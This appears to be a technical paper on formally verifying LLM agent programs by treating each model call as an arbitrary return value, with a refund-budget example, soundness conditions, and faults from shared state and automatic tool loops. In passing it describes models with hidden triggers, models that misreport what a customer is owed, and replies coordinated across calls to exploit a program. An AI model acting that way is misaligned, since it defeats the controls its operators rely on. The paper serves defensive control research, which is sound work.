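# Soundness Conditions for Treating a Language Model Call as an Arbitrary Return Value

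## Agent programs, model calls and the arbitrary-return abstraction

Program verification means proving mathematically that a piece of software meets a stated requirement every time it runs. This is difficult for software built around a language model, a trained system that produces text in response to text, because nobody can write down in advance what the model will produce. One approach, called the arbitrary-return abstraction, is to assume that the model can return anything and prove that the surrounding software behaves safely whatever comes back. This works only if the model can affect what the proof is about solely through the value it returns, and the hard part is working out when that is true.

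### From a reply to an action

An agent program, which engineers often call a harness, is the ordinary software that sends prompts to a language model, reads its replies and carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's input. The provider's software turns this text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens one at a time, and these are turned back into text. A model call is one such exchange, from sending the request to receiving an outcome.

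The reply either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the agent program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply requests no tool call. Bolin notes that one user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

A requested tool call is still only data. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends a request that lists some tools, receives a tool call, executes its own code with the arguments from that call, sends the output back in another request, and receives a final answer or more tool calls. One of the guide's sample tools issues refunds for a lost order. The model supplies the tool name and arguments, and the developer's code issues the refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model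 never runs anything on its own" and that either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation.

An agent program can check a model's reply before acting on it, which is worthwhile because some actions cannot be undone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists unauthorized financial transactions among the irreversible effects of agents' plans. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that treats every proposed tool call as untrusted data and compares it with a written policy before the tool runs. On a customer-service benchmark with five models, agents executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the policy without the checker and none with it.

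### States, runs and arbitrary values

A proof has to cover every run, including those missed by a benchmark that found zero violations, so it needs an exact definition of a run. A state assigns a value to each variable of the program. A run is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by a step of the program. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up within a finite stretch of a run. "The total paid never exceeds $100" is a safety property, because any violation includes a specific payment that crosses the limit. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer may still come however long a customer has waited.

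An invariant is a statement that is true in every state a program can reach, or every time the program reaches a chosen point, such as the top of a loop. Verifiers usually prove an invariant by induction, showing that it is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

When a step is too complicated to describe exactly, the verifier can substitute an over-approximation, a description that allows every behaviour of the real step and possibly more. The most drastic kind is havoc, which gives a variable an arbitrary value. Donaldson's university lecture *Static Program Verification (ctd.)* gives the example of a program that sets *x* to 5 and then havocs *x*, after which either claim, that *x* equals 5 or that it does not, may fail. In the manual for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the chapter *Statements* specifies "an arbitrary but type-correct value", so a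 havocked integer can be any integer but never a piece of text.

Under havoc, a proof fails if even one possible return value leads to a violation, however unlikely that value is. Diffblue's *CProver manual* warns against confusing arbitrary values with random ones, which come with probabilities and would therefore allow one to argue that the bad values are unlikely.

An abstraction is sound if any property proved with it also holds of the real system. An over-approximation is sound for safety properties because the proof covers every real run. It may also cover runs that cannot occur in the real system, so it can raise false alarms, in which the proof fails for a correct program. Donaldson gives a function that returns at once if *z* is negative, and otherwise sets *x* to either 0 or *z*, depending on another variable *t*, and then asserts that *x* is not negative. If the verifier havocs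 *t*, meaning that it lets *t* take any value, the proof still succeeds because both branches leave *x* non-negative. If it havocs *x* just before the assertion, the proof fails even though the original function is correct.

Leaving behaviours out is the worse mistake. Certora's *Glossary*, written for users of a verifier for blockchain contracts, calls such under-approximations "more dangerous", because a property that passes the check may still fail in the real code. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a business agent whose language model proposes prices and advertising budgets, with a rule-based component that corrects bad proposals. A model checker, a tool that explores the reachable states one by one, found no violation in 174 million states, and the paper concludes that certain mistakes are impossible "regardless of what the LLM proposes". But the search covered only four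 price changes (−50%, 0%, +20% and +60%) and six advertising budgets, so it did not include a proposal to raise the price by 35%, which havoc would have included. That proposal may well be safe, but showing that takes a further argument.

### The refund agent

Suppose a company lets a language model decide on refunds, within a total budget of $100. The agent program keeps a variable *spent*, which starts at 0. In each round it asks the model for a decision:

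```
spent := 0
repeat
    reply := call_model(prompt)
    if reply is refund(a), where a is a whole number,
       and a ≥ 0, and spent + a ≤ 100
    then
        pay(a)
        spent := spent + a
```

The program pays nothing on any other reply. If the first three replies are refund(60), refund(70) and refund(40), the program pays 60, rejects 70 because the total would be 130, and pays 40. After that it accepts only refund(0).

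The running total is essential because a limit on each refund does not limit their sum. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that allows only the user John to process refunds, and only for amounts under $500. Under that rule, John could process twenty refunds of $499, for a total of $9,980.

To prove the $100 limit, replace the model call by havoc, so that *reply* takes any value whatever. Let *paid* stand for the total that has left the company's account. The program does not store this number; it exists only for the sake of the proof. The requirement is that *paid* never exceeds 100, and the invariant, true at the start of every round, is

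*paid* = *spent*, and 0 ≤ *spent* ≤ 100.

At the start of the first round, *paid* and *spent* are both 0, so the invariant is true. Assume it is true at the start of some round. Havoc changes *reply*, which the invariant does not mention, so the invariant is still true when the program reaches the test. If the reply fails the test, the program pays nothing and both numbers stay the same. If the reply is refund(*a*) and passes, the payment raises *paid* to *spent* + *a*, which the test has ensured is at most 100. The program then adds *a* to *spent*, which makes the two numbers equal again, and *spent* is still at least 0 because *a* is not negative. The invariant is therefore true at the start of the next round and, by induction, at the start of every round. Between the payment and the update, *paid* is also at most 100, so the program never pays more than $100 in total for any sequence of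 replies.

The induction fails without the equation *paid* = *spent*, because the test compares *spent* with the limit, while the requirement is about *paid*. If we knew only that *paid* is at most 100, the test would not show whether the next payment would take *paid* over the limit.

The condition *a* ≥ 0 is easy to forget, but havoc exposes the omission. Suppose the programmer left it out and *spent* is 100. The reply refund(−100) passes the test, because the sum is 0. If the payment service ignores negative amounts, no money comes back, yet *spent* falls to 0 and the next reply can draw another $100. A tester might never think of that reply, but anyone attempting the proof would find the problem immediately, because *paid* and *spent* no longer agree.

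What "any value" covers depends on the declared type of the reply. If the type is text, the proof must cover every possible string, and the code that recognises refund(*a*) in a string must be correct. If the type is a structured request, the proof assumes that something upstream delivers only requests of that type. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls follow the developer's declared format, and describes conformity without it as best effort. It also advises developers to assume that a reply may contain several tool calls. The refund agent receives text and pays nothing if the reply is malformed or contains more than one request.

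### Why the proof needs no facts about the model

The main attraction of this abstraction is that the proof does not depend on how the model was trained, what it can do, or whether it has anything like intentions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) build a general method on this property and apply it to PocketFlow, a small agent framework. They represent the model as a Dafny procedure with an empty body, so the verifier must allow for every value of the declared type. They compare the result to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails and so do not depend on the rest of the reactor working. They argue that safety training and monitoring of a model's written reasoning both depend on properties of learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify, and they cite experiments in which hidden triggers in models persisted through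 standard safety training.

The refund proof still holds if the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose a model behaves well until a certain phrase appears in a customer's message, and from then on requests the largest refund it can get. The trigger affects which value comes back, and the proof already covers all of them. It also covers a model that misreports what a customer is owed, returning refund(40) where an honest one would return refund(0), because the program stays within its budget on either reply. Coordination between calls, such as a twentieth reply that carries out a plan begun in the first, doesn't affect the proof either, because the induction ranges over all sequences of replies. The abstraction also doesn't assume consistency, since, as Diffblue points out, separate calls to a function left unspecified in this way can return different results for the same inputs.

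For the same reason, the proof does not weaken as models improve. A more capable model can choose more cleverly among the possible replies, but the proof already covers all of them. The company can switch to a newer model and keep the proof, as long as the program stays the same.

Similar reasoning appears in commercial products. AWS describes a service that checks each action passing through its gateway, outside the agent's own code, "regardless of how the agent is implemented". Its security blog argues that this approach can scale only if reasoning about the policies is easier than reasoning about the agent's behaviour. A person can read a few lines of refund code. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting the stored memory of agents, likewise states theorems "for arbitrary agent strategies", though it notes that the proof checker does not certify that the mathematical model matches a deployed harness.

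The proof guarantees only the stated property. The refund agent may still pay its $100 to a fraudster, and a program that refused every request would also meet the requirement. Dantas and colleagues report a study of tool-using agents in which a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation. Sankar and colleagues measured zero violations, but only of the policy their checker enforces. A language model judge applying the benchmark's full written policy flagged 9.7% of episodes without the checker and 5.6% with it. The judge is fallible, but the remaining cases are a reminder that the proof does not cover requirements nobody has formalised. Moon and Varshney similarly exclude truthfulness from their method, because it depends on what the text means and their properties concern only actions, events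 and program state.

Even for the $100 limit, the argument covers lies, triggers and plans only as long as they act through returned values. The induction relies on the model call changing only *reply* and leaving *spent* and *paid* as they were. Havoc does this by definition, but whether a real model call does depends on the system. Bolin's sample request to OpenAI's servers includes a provider-supplied web search tool, and Anthropic can run code on its own servers before the developer's program receives any reply. Sankar and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on every consequential tool call passing through the checker. Moon and Varshney assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every relevant outside effect passes through the interface they verified. If something moves money or changes *spent* while the program is waiting, the total can exceed $100 even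 though the program handles every possible reply correctly.

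## What makes the abstraction sound

The refund proof relied on the model call changing only *reply*. Real calls have other effects. To determine which of them a proof can ignore, we need a description of the real call that includes all its effects, and a precise way to compare it with the simplified call in the proof.

### The real call and its replacement

Let *s* be the state of the agent program and *w* the state of the outside world, which includes the provider's servers, the company's bank account and any database the program uses. A real model call starts from *s* and *w* and leads to an outcome *o*, a new program state *s′*, a new outside world *w′*, and a list *e* of the events that happened along the way, such as payments:

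(*s*, *w*) → (*o*, *s′*, *w′*, *e*)

The prompt is part of *s*. The outcome is a returned value, a reported failure, or no return. If the call does not return, *s′* and *w′* are the states reached so far. The arrow stands for a relation that lists every combination that can occur, because the same starting point can lead to different results.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses a similar definition for calls to code outside the program. The definition relates the arguments and the memory before the call to the result, the memory afterwards and the events in between. CompCert assumes, as an axiom, that an unknown outside function obeys certain rules, without defining what the function does. For example, the result fits the declared type, the call does not alter memory that it has no permission to write, and it produces at most one event.

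*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives a definition for systems built on language models that describes their internals in more detail. An "agentic oracle" has a hidden state and may have access to an environment of files, databases and websites. When it receives a query, it may query other models, run tools and revise its plan. This activity determines a response and a new hidden state, but the caller receives only the response. In the notation above, *w* includes both the hidden state and the environment.

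The arbitrary-return abstraction replaces all of this with a much simpler call. For a declared type *T*, the abstract call can do the following and nothing else:

(*s*, *w*) → (*v*, *s*, *w*, no events), for every *v* in *T*

No real call fits this description exactly, because clocks advance while the program waits and the provider's servers change state. The abstraction is still sound if these differences affect neither the property nor any code that runs later.

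### The matching theorem

The real system is the agent program with its real model calls, and the abstract system is the same program with each model call replaced by the abstract one. We define each state to include a record of everything that has happened so far that is relevant to the property. In the refund example, that record is the payment history, from which we can work out *paid* at every moment.

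Suppose we can define what it means for a real state *x* and an abstract state *y* to match, in such a way that:

1. Every starting state of the real system matches some starting state of the abstract system.
2. If *x* and *y* match, and the real system can step from *x* to *x′*, then the abstract system can go from *y*, in zero or more steps, to some *y′* that matches *x′*.
3. If *x* and *y* match, and the record in *x* violates the property, then the record in *y* violates it too.

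The theorem states that if no run of the abstract system violates the safety property, then no run of the real system does.

To prove this, suppose that some real run violates the property. Any violation of a safety property occurs within finitely many steps, so there is a finite run *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ where the record in *x*ₙ violates the property. By the first requirement, some abstract starting state *y*₀ matches *x*₀. If *y*ᵢ matches *x*ᵢ, then by the second requirement the abstract system can continue from *y*ᵢ to some *y*ᵢ₊₁ that matches *x*ᵢ₊₁. By induction, some abstract run reaches a state *y*ₙ that matches *x*ₙ. By the third requirement, the record in *y*ₙ violates the property. But we assumed that no abstract run violates it, so no real run can either.

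The proof works because the abstract system can return any reply the real model returns. If the real replies are refund(60), refund(70) and refund(40), then one of the abstract runs has these same three replies in this order, and the safety proof covers that run.

A model call may take many steps, and the abstract system must match each of them. Suppose a tool on the provider's servers moves $200 out of the company's account during a call and moves it back a second later. The balance is the same before and after the call, but the recorded total exceeded the $100 limit in between.

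This style of argument is called forward simulation. Attie (2008) explains in *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* that forward simulation preserves safety properties but not liveness properties, which require something good to eventually happen. In the refund agent, the abstract call always returns, so we could prove that the program always gets a decision from the model, even though a real call might never return. Moon and Varshney prove their guarantee for PocketFlow with a theorem of the same kind, which also compares outside events step by step.

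### Five conditions

To apply the theorem, let a real state and an abstract state match when they agree on everything that later code reads and everything that the property is about. The ordinary steps of the program then cause no difficulty, because the same code working on the same data can do the same thing in both systems. That leaves the model calls, for which five conditions are enough:

1. The value that reaches the program lies in *T*.
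2. The call leaves unchanged all state that later code reads, both inside the program and outside it.
3. No outside effect that matters to the property occurs during the call.
4. The abstract call includes every outcome that changes which code runs next, such as a reported failure.
5. The property does not depend on anything the abstraction erases, such as how long the call takes, how large the reply is or who else receives a copy.

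Suppose that all five conditions hold and that the two states match when a call begins. If the real call ends, it ends with a value in *T* or with a failure that the abstract call also allows, so the abstract call can end in the same way. Everything that later code reads is still the same in both systems, and neither record has gained a relevant event, so the states still match. If the real call never returns, the abstract system can take zero steps. The property doesn't depend on anything the abstraction erases, so it has the same truth value in matching states. All three requirements of the theorem are therefore met.

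The refund agent shows what can go wrong when the declared type of a reply excludes values that the parser accepts. Suppose the type allows only amounts of zero or more, so the programmer leaves out the test *a* ≥ 0. If the parser still accepts refund(−100), the program can overspend as in the earlier example, but this time the proof succeeds because it covers only amounts of zero or more. In PocketFlow, Moon and Varshney place the parser and the code that passes its results to the verified program in the trusted base, which is everything a proof relies on without proving it.

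A change to *spent* during the call is just as damaging. Suppose the library that sends the request also saves the program's session, and after a dropped connection it restores an old copy in which *spent* is 0. If the company has already paid $60, the reply refund(100) passes the test, and the total reaches $160. The same could happen if the program kept *spent* in a database that changed during the call.

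Sometimes it is easy to confirm that a call does not change state. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes the verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system. One of seL4's functions reads a hardware register with a single assembly instruction. The proof assumes only that this function does not change the machine's memory, and a person can check that at a glance. It takes far more work to check a library that sends requests over a network, keeps sessions and retries after errors.

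An outside effect can break the limit even if the program's variables don't change. A provider-run tool is one that the provider's servers run or call before the model call returns. If such a tool sends a customer $60 directly, *spent* stays at 0 and the program can still pay out another $100.

Failures matter because programs often contain code to handle them. Suppose the refund agent pays each customer a $20 apology whenever a model call fails, without checking the budget. Six failures would cost $120. If the abstract call always returns a value, the verifier treats the apology code as unreachable and doesn't check it. To fix this, let the abstract call return either a value in *T* or a failure. The proof then correctly fails at the apology payment.

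The proof cannot show that every call finishes within ten seconds, because the abstract call has no duration. The final condition also excludes requirements that concern many runs at once. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs of a system. Suppose an over-approximation allows ten runs, nine that take 0.1 seconds and one that takes 3 seconds. The mean is 0.39 seconds, which meets a limit of one second. A real system that produces only the slow run stays within the over-approximation, but its mean is 3 seconds. Confidentiality requirements also compare runs, so they do not automatically carry over to the real system either.

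Some formal models build several of the conditions into the definition of a call. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the language model writes a small program that a type checker must accept before it runs. A call produces either an accepted program or a marker that means "nothing", and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, including the memory and the history of inputs and outputs. The type checker enforces the condition on values, and the marker represents failure. But the unchanged state is part of the definition, so the proof does not establish that a real call behaves this way.

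### When a condition can fail without harm

The five conditions are sufficient together, but a proof may still be valid when one of them fails. Suppose the library adds a summary of the conversation to *prompt* during each call. This breaks the condition on state, because later code reads *prompt*. But the refund agent uses *prompt* only as input to the next model call. The proof already allows that call to return anything, so it covers any reply the change could lead to.

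More generally, a hidden change to an item is harmless if the proof treats every later read of that item as arbitrary. Matching states then no longer have to agree on the item, because the abstract program can read any value, including the one the real program reads. For example, the verifier could apply havoc each time the program reads a customer's delivery note from a database. This wouldn't work for the variable *spent*, because the program might then read 0 after paying $100, and the budget test would be useless.

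Violating the condition on outcomes can also be harmless. If the program stops permanently whenever a call fails, the abstract system does not need to represent failures, because a real run that ends this way looks like an abstract run that has not yet passed the call.

Some relevant outside effects also do no harm. Suppose the limit applies to the net amount paid, and a provider-run tool cancels an earlier refund, returning $40 to the company's account. Then *paid* no longer equals *spent*, and the original invariant is false. But a weaker invariant, that *paid* is at most *spent* and *spent* is at most 100, still holds and is enough to prove the limit. For the theorem, we can let a real state match an abstract state in which the company has paid the same amount or more, so any real violation still implies an abstract one.

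Even step-by-step matching is stricter than necessary. *A theory of normed simulations* proves that a form of it guarantees a corresponding abstract run for every real run, but that some such correspondences cannot be established this way. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) shows that forward simulation is strictly stronger than refinement, which here means that every visible behaviour of one system is also possible in the other.

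Forward simulation can fail for a model call even when the abstraction is sound. Suppose the real model produces its reply one word at a time, while the abstract call chooses the whole reply at the start. Both can produce exactly the same replies, but once the abstract call has chosen, the real model might produce a different ending, which the abstract call can no longer match. Letting the abstract call choose its reply at the end solves the problem.

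### Memory and correlation between calls

The abstraction chooses each reply without regard to earlier ones, which may seem risky because a real model call may depend on earlier calls. The provider may store the conversation, or the model may write notes to a file that it reads during the next call. Wang points out that with such hidden state, the same query can have different response probabilities at different times.

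Hidden state that a model keeps between calls doesn't invalidate a safety proof, because the proof covers every sequence of replies. With ten possible replies and three calls, there are 1,000 sequences. A model with memory might produce only some of them, such as those that repeat its first answer, or produce some far more often than others, but it can't produce one outside the 1,000. The abstract system can omit the hidden state because the program's code doesn't read it.

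Correlation matters to arguments about probability. Suppose a program makes a payment only if three model calls approve it, and each call wrongly approves a bad payment 1% of the time. All three will approve a bad payment one time in a million if their errors are independent, but one time in a hundred if they always make the same mistakes. Correlation can't invalidate a proof based on havoc, because the proof never uses the error rates. It must show that the payment is safe even if all three calls approve it.

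The proof must allow a new value at each call, even when the prompt is the same. An unknown model could instead be represented as an arbitrary but fixed function, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Suppose a program calls the model twice with the same prompt, checks that the amount in the first reply is within budget, and then pays the amount in the second. If the model is a fixed function, the two replies are equal and the program is safe. But a real model could return refund(40) the first time and refund(4000) the second. Proving the program safe for every fixed function therefore doesn't prove it safe for a real model.

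Zhou and colleagues represent the model as a fixed function and state that they leave out its randomness. They argue that randomness does not affect the properties they study, because these depend on each generated program passing the type checker, not on two calls giving the same answer. If a proof needs the same prompt to always give the same answer, they suggest storing each reply and reusing it, so that the real program also satisfies the fixed-function assumption.

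Moon and Varshney let the model's reply depend on the entire history of the run. The history grows with every step, so two calls with the same prompt have different histories and can get different replies. This also covers a model that replies at random, since each run has a particular series of random choices and the theorem holds for every such series.

The same distinction appears in verification tools. In Dafny, the programming language that Moon and Varshney use, a function's result can depend only on its declared inputs. *Modeling External State Correctly* (2023), a page on the Dafny project's wiki, gives an example of a programmer forgetting this. Outside code stores a table of entries, and the programmer declares the table's contents as a function of its address alone. Adding an entry does not change the address, so Dafny concludes that the contents have not changed. But the specification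 of the adding operation requires the contents to include the new entry. From this contradiction Dafny can prove any statement, including false ones. A model call with hidden state should likewise be a procedure that can return something new each time, not a function of the prompt.

### Any value and any behaviour

These conditions are needed even though the proof already assumes the worst possible output, because a call may do more than return a value. The glossary of the blockchain verifier Certora classes a replacement that returns any value as an over-approximation, because it covers every value the original code could return. That reasoning is complete only if the original code does nothing except return a value. If a call sends $500 to a stranger and then returns refund(0), the returned value is harmless, but the abstraction leaves out the payment.

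The objection rests on confusing any value with any behaviour. Theorists model any behaviour with a separate command, which Edsger Dijkstra called abort. *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules* (2025) describes it as a command that "can do any behaviour whatsoever" and places it highest in an ordering of commands by what they allow. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) gives a similar ordering, in which havoc comes below a command called Fail, so havoc is not the most permissive command.

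Replacing a model call with abort is always sound. Abort can do anything the real call does, so the replacement requires none of the five conditions. However, the resulting proof shows almost nothing. *Reasoning about distributive laws in a concurrent refinement algebra* (2024) states the law that abort followed by any command is equal to abort, so code that runs after the call can't restore any guarantee. If the first model call in the refund agent is abort, the call itself might pay out a million dollars, and the later budget test makes no difference. We could still prove facts about what the program does before its first model call, and properties that no behaviour could violate, but not the $100 limit.

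There are options between these extremes. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) assumes nothing about a read operation and represents it as a step that gives the program's variables arbitrary values. This is still too permissive for the refund agent. If the call could change every variable, *spent* might become −900, and refund(1000) would pass the test. The call itself would pay nothing, but the program would break the limit immediately afterwards. Verification tools offer abstractions of different strengths, and the right one depends on what the real call can change.

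The proof of seL4 takes a middle option, which allows far more than an arbitrary return value but doesn't allow everything. Gerwin Klein and colleagues represent a running program as a step that can change any state user programs can access, so the proof covers programs that are "benign, buggy, or malicious". Klein explained on the seL4 mailing list that the step cannot change the core's own protected state, or memory that the hardware has not made available to the program. The proof relies on the hardware to enforce these limits. Klein also mentions an unpublished proof that no instruction on ARM processors has effects beyond those the model allows.

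A frame condition specifies which parts of the state a call may change, with the rest staying the same. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* explains that an access policy can supply a frame condition for an untrusted component if the system enforces the policy. The proof then needs no facts about the component's code. The arbitrary-return abstraction has an especially strict frame condition, which allows the call to change only the variable that receives the reply.

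Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about External Calls*, study calls from trusted code to unknown and possibly hostile code. They argue that such calls "need not have arbitrary effects" if the trusted code limits what the unknown code can reach. In their main example, a shop requests payment by calling a method that the buyer supplies and passing it the shop's account. The shop then checks its balance and sends the item if the balance has gone up by the item's price.

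The arbitrary-return abstraction would be wrong here even for an honest buyer, because it assumes that the balance stays the same during the call. For any price above zero, a verifier would conclude that the shop never sends anything, and would never examine the code that sends items. If the abstraction instead allowed any behaviour during the call, the buyer could empty the shop's account, and the verifier could prove nothing useful.

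Withdrawing money requires a key that outside code can't forge. Drossopoulou and colleagues prove that the balance can't fall during the call if the buyer has no way to reach the key when the call begins and the shop's code never gives the key away. This guarantee depends on all the code that handles accounts, not only on the method that transfers money. In one faulty version, the transfer method correctly requires the key, but another method lets anyone replace it. A buyer could install a new key during the call, use it to withdraw 1,000 from the account, and then return an ordinary value.

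## Program state that can change during the call

The refund proof assumes that *spent* has the same value after a model call as before it. In a real program, whether this holds depends on the library that sends the request and everything that library calls, code that the verifier usually doesn't see. It also depends on anything else that runs while the program waits.

### How verifiers treat calls to unknown code

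The problem is older than language models, because programs have long called libraries whose source code is missing. *Discovering Specifications for Unknown Procedures* (Craciun, Luo and colleagues, 2010) lists how verifiers have dealt with it. Some stopped at the first unknown call and left the rest of the program unverified. Others skipped the call, or treated it as the assignment of an arbitrary value without side effects, which is the arbitrary-return abstraction. Both of these latter approaches "can be unsound in general".

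Their own method derives what the unknown procedure must do for the program to be correct. At the call, it divides memory into the part that the procedure can reach from its arguments and the rest, which the method carries over unchanged. It then continues through the caller's code and derives the requirement from what the remaining steps need to succeed. A developer can check this requirement once the procedure's code is available. For the refund agent, the requirement would be that the call does not change *spent*, and a developer could check it against every function that the library might run. The division of memory is correct only if the procedure cannot reach the rest another way, such as through a global variable.

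CBMC, a verifier for C programs, can generate a stub, a stand-in for a function with no available code. According to the CPROVER manual's *Automatically Generating Properties*, the default stub does nothing and returns an arbitrary value. A separate havoc option also gives arbitrary values to user-selected parameters and global variables, but it doesn't follow pointers. In the manual's linked-list example, the stub changes the node it receives but none of the later nodes. If an agent program passed the library a session object that points to a separate budget object, the stub would leave *spent* in the budget object unchanged, although the real library could follow the pointer and overwrite it.

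Certora's verifier lets the user choose how to replace a call from one blockchain contract to another. Certora's *The Methods Block* describes these replacements, called summaries, and is unusually direct about which of them are sound:

| Summary | What the call may change | When it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| NONDET | Nothing, apart from money sent with the call | For view functions, which only read state |
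| HAVOC_ECF | The state of every contract except the one under verification, whose balance also cannot fall except by money sent with the call | Not in general, because it assumes that the called code never calls back |
| HAVOC_ALL | The state and balance of every contract | Always |

All three allow any return value. HAVOC_ALL is sound because it assumes nothing, but Certora warns that it "obliterates all knowledge" of the contract's state before the call, and this would include the value of *spent*.

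If the user doesn't choose a summary, Certora's verifier applies a default based on the kind of call. It uses NONDET for functions declared as read-only and HAVOC_ECF for most other unknown calls. Library code on a blockchain can run directly on the caller's storage, so the default for library calls allows any change to that storage. Similarly, a library that sends requests to a language model normally runs in the same memory as the agent program. By Certora's standards, a model call would qualify for NONDET only if it behaved like a read-only function.

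Dafny requires the programmer to write the frame condition as a *modifies* clause, which lists the objects that a method may change. Dafny assumes that all other objects stay the same. *Modeling External State Correctly* also shows that omitting this clause for outside code leads to the same kind of contradiction as declaring the table as a function of its address. The specification of Put, the method that adds an entry, requires the table to change, but without the clause Dafny assumes that the table stays the same.

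The wiki page recommends catching such mistakes by writing a dummy version of the outside code in Dafny. If the *modifies* clause is missing, Dafny rejects the dummy Put for changing an object the clause should have listed.

Neither the contradiction nor the dummy would reveal a missing clause on a model call. Put has a postcondition about the table, which conflicts with the assumption that the table stays the same. The specification of a model call usually guarantees only a value of the right type, so it doesn't conflict with such an assumption. A dummy that always returns refund(0) also satisfies the specification without changing any object, but this shows only that the assumptions are consistent, and they can still be false. Dafny would accept the refund proof even if the real call changed *spent*.

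### Local functions that run before the call returns

Whether a model call can change program state depends on what the programmer counts as the call. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, like OpenAI's guide, describes the application running every function itself. But if the developer passes Python functions along with the prompt to Google's Python SDK, the SDK calls them automatically and returns the results to the model, according to its documentation. The TypeScript version allows ten remote calls by default and lets the developer switch the feature off. With the feature on, a line of code that looks like a request for text can run several of the developer's functions before it returns.

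Anthropic's *Tool Runner (SDK)* describes a similar component, which executes each tool the model requests, sends back the result and manages the conversation. The example code shows how to receive only the final message, after all the tools have run. Anthropic recommends a hand-written loop for developers who need human approval or conditional execution. Its Agent SDK contains the loop behind the coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's description, this loop repeats rounds of model output and tool execution "without yielding control back to your code".

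To see what this can do to a proof, suppose the company wants the refund agent to begin each day with a clean record, and the developer provides a tool for this:

```
function start_new_day()
    spent := 0

repeat
    reply := call_model(prompt, tools = [start_new_day])
    (test the reply, pay, and update spent as before)
```

The developer intends the tool for mornings, but the model can request it at any time. Suppose the company has already paid $100. During the next call, the model requests start_new_day, the kit runs it, and *spent* falls to 0. The model then returns refund(100), which passes the test, and the total reaches $200. The model can do this in every round, so the total no longer has a limit.

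The original proof covers the reply refund(100), but its claim that the call changes only *reply* is false. When the program reaches the test, *paid* is 100 and *spent* is 0, so the invariant *paid* = *spent* is false.

An abstraction like NONDET or CBMC's default stub would miss this, because it keeps *spent* fixed during the call. HAVOC_ECF would miss it too, because it assumes the called code never calls back into the caller, and here the kit calls the developer's function. HAVOC_ALL would correctly reject the program, but it would also reject the original refund agent, which has no such tool.

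The simplest repair is to treat each request to the provider as a separate model call. A hand-written loop does this, and start_new_day runs between calls as ordinary program code. The verifier then analyzes the line that sets *spent* to 0, and the proof fails as it should. A developer who prefers the automatic kit can get the same result by including the kit's loop in the verified program. After each request, the loop may run any of the supplied functions with any arguments of the right type. This approach requires the developer to know how the kit's loop works and to check it again when the kit changes.

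The Agent SDK also supports hooks, functions that run at certain points in the loop, such as just before a tool runs. A hook can reject a tool call, so it is a natural place to enforce a budget. Anthropic notes that hooks run in the application's process, so they may also be able to change the program's variables. The proof must therefore include the code of every hook.

The Agent SDK can run read-only tools concurrently but runs state-changing tools one at a time. It treats a developer's own tools as state-changing unless the developer marks them as read-only. If a developer marks a refund tool as read-only by mistake, two calls to it could run at once, read the same remaining budget, and both spend it.

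### Shared objects, files and other users

A call can change program state even if it runs none of the developer's functions. In Python, passing an object to a function gives the function access to the original, not a copy. If the refund agent keeps *prompt* and *spent* in one session object and passes that object to the library, the library can change both. Passing only the prompt string prevents this, because Python strings cannot be changed after they are created.

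Tools can also edit files that the program reads later. Claude Code adds the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, to every request. If a tool edits this file during a call, later prompts change, which is harmless because the proof already allows any reply to any prompt. But if the refund agent read its $100 limit from a settings file in the same folder, a tool that can edit files could raise it to $10,000, and the program would then enforce the wrong limit.

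Other threads, programs and people can also act while a call is in progress. Suppose two copies of the refund agent keep *spent* in a shared database. Each copy calculates the remaining budget before the call so that it can include the figure in the prompt, and then reuses the figure to test the reply:

```
left := 100 - spent
reply := call_model(prompt, left)
if reply is refund(a), where 0 ≤ a ≤ left
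then
    pay(a)
    spent := spent + a
```

This is safe if only one copy is running, because *left* still equals 100 − *spent* when the call returns. But two copies can each calculate that $100 is left, wait for the model, receive refund(100) and pay it, for a total of $200. The arbitrary-return abstraction misses this error because it keeps *spent* fixed during the call.

The security literature calls this fault a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability. A program checks a fact and later acts on it, although the fact may have changed in between. A slow model call gives other users more time to change it. The original refund agent reads *spent* after the reply arrives, so the gap between check and use is much shorter but still exists. If *spent* is 40 and both copies test refund(60) before either has updated the total, both payments go ahead and the company pays $160 in total.

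Agents that share data often work from outdated values. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a way to coordinate several agents, notes that a value an agent has read stays in its context even after another agent changes the original. An outdated value there may lead the model to make a poor decision, but a proof based on havoc already covers every decision the model could make. An outdated value in the program's own variable *left* does affect the proof, because the program uses *left* to decide whether to pay.

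According to *S-Bus* (2026), the common agent frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI do not control who may write to shared mutable state, so they provide little protection against that state changing during a call. The paper cites an analysis of 200 production traces in which consistency errors made up 23–31% of LangGraph failures.

### Measurements of check-then-use faults in agents

Researchers have only recently begun to study these faults in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey published in July, lists just two papers on them.

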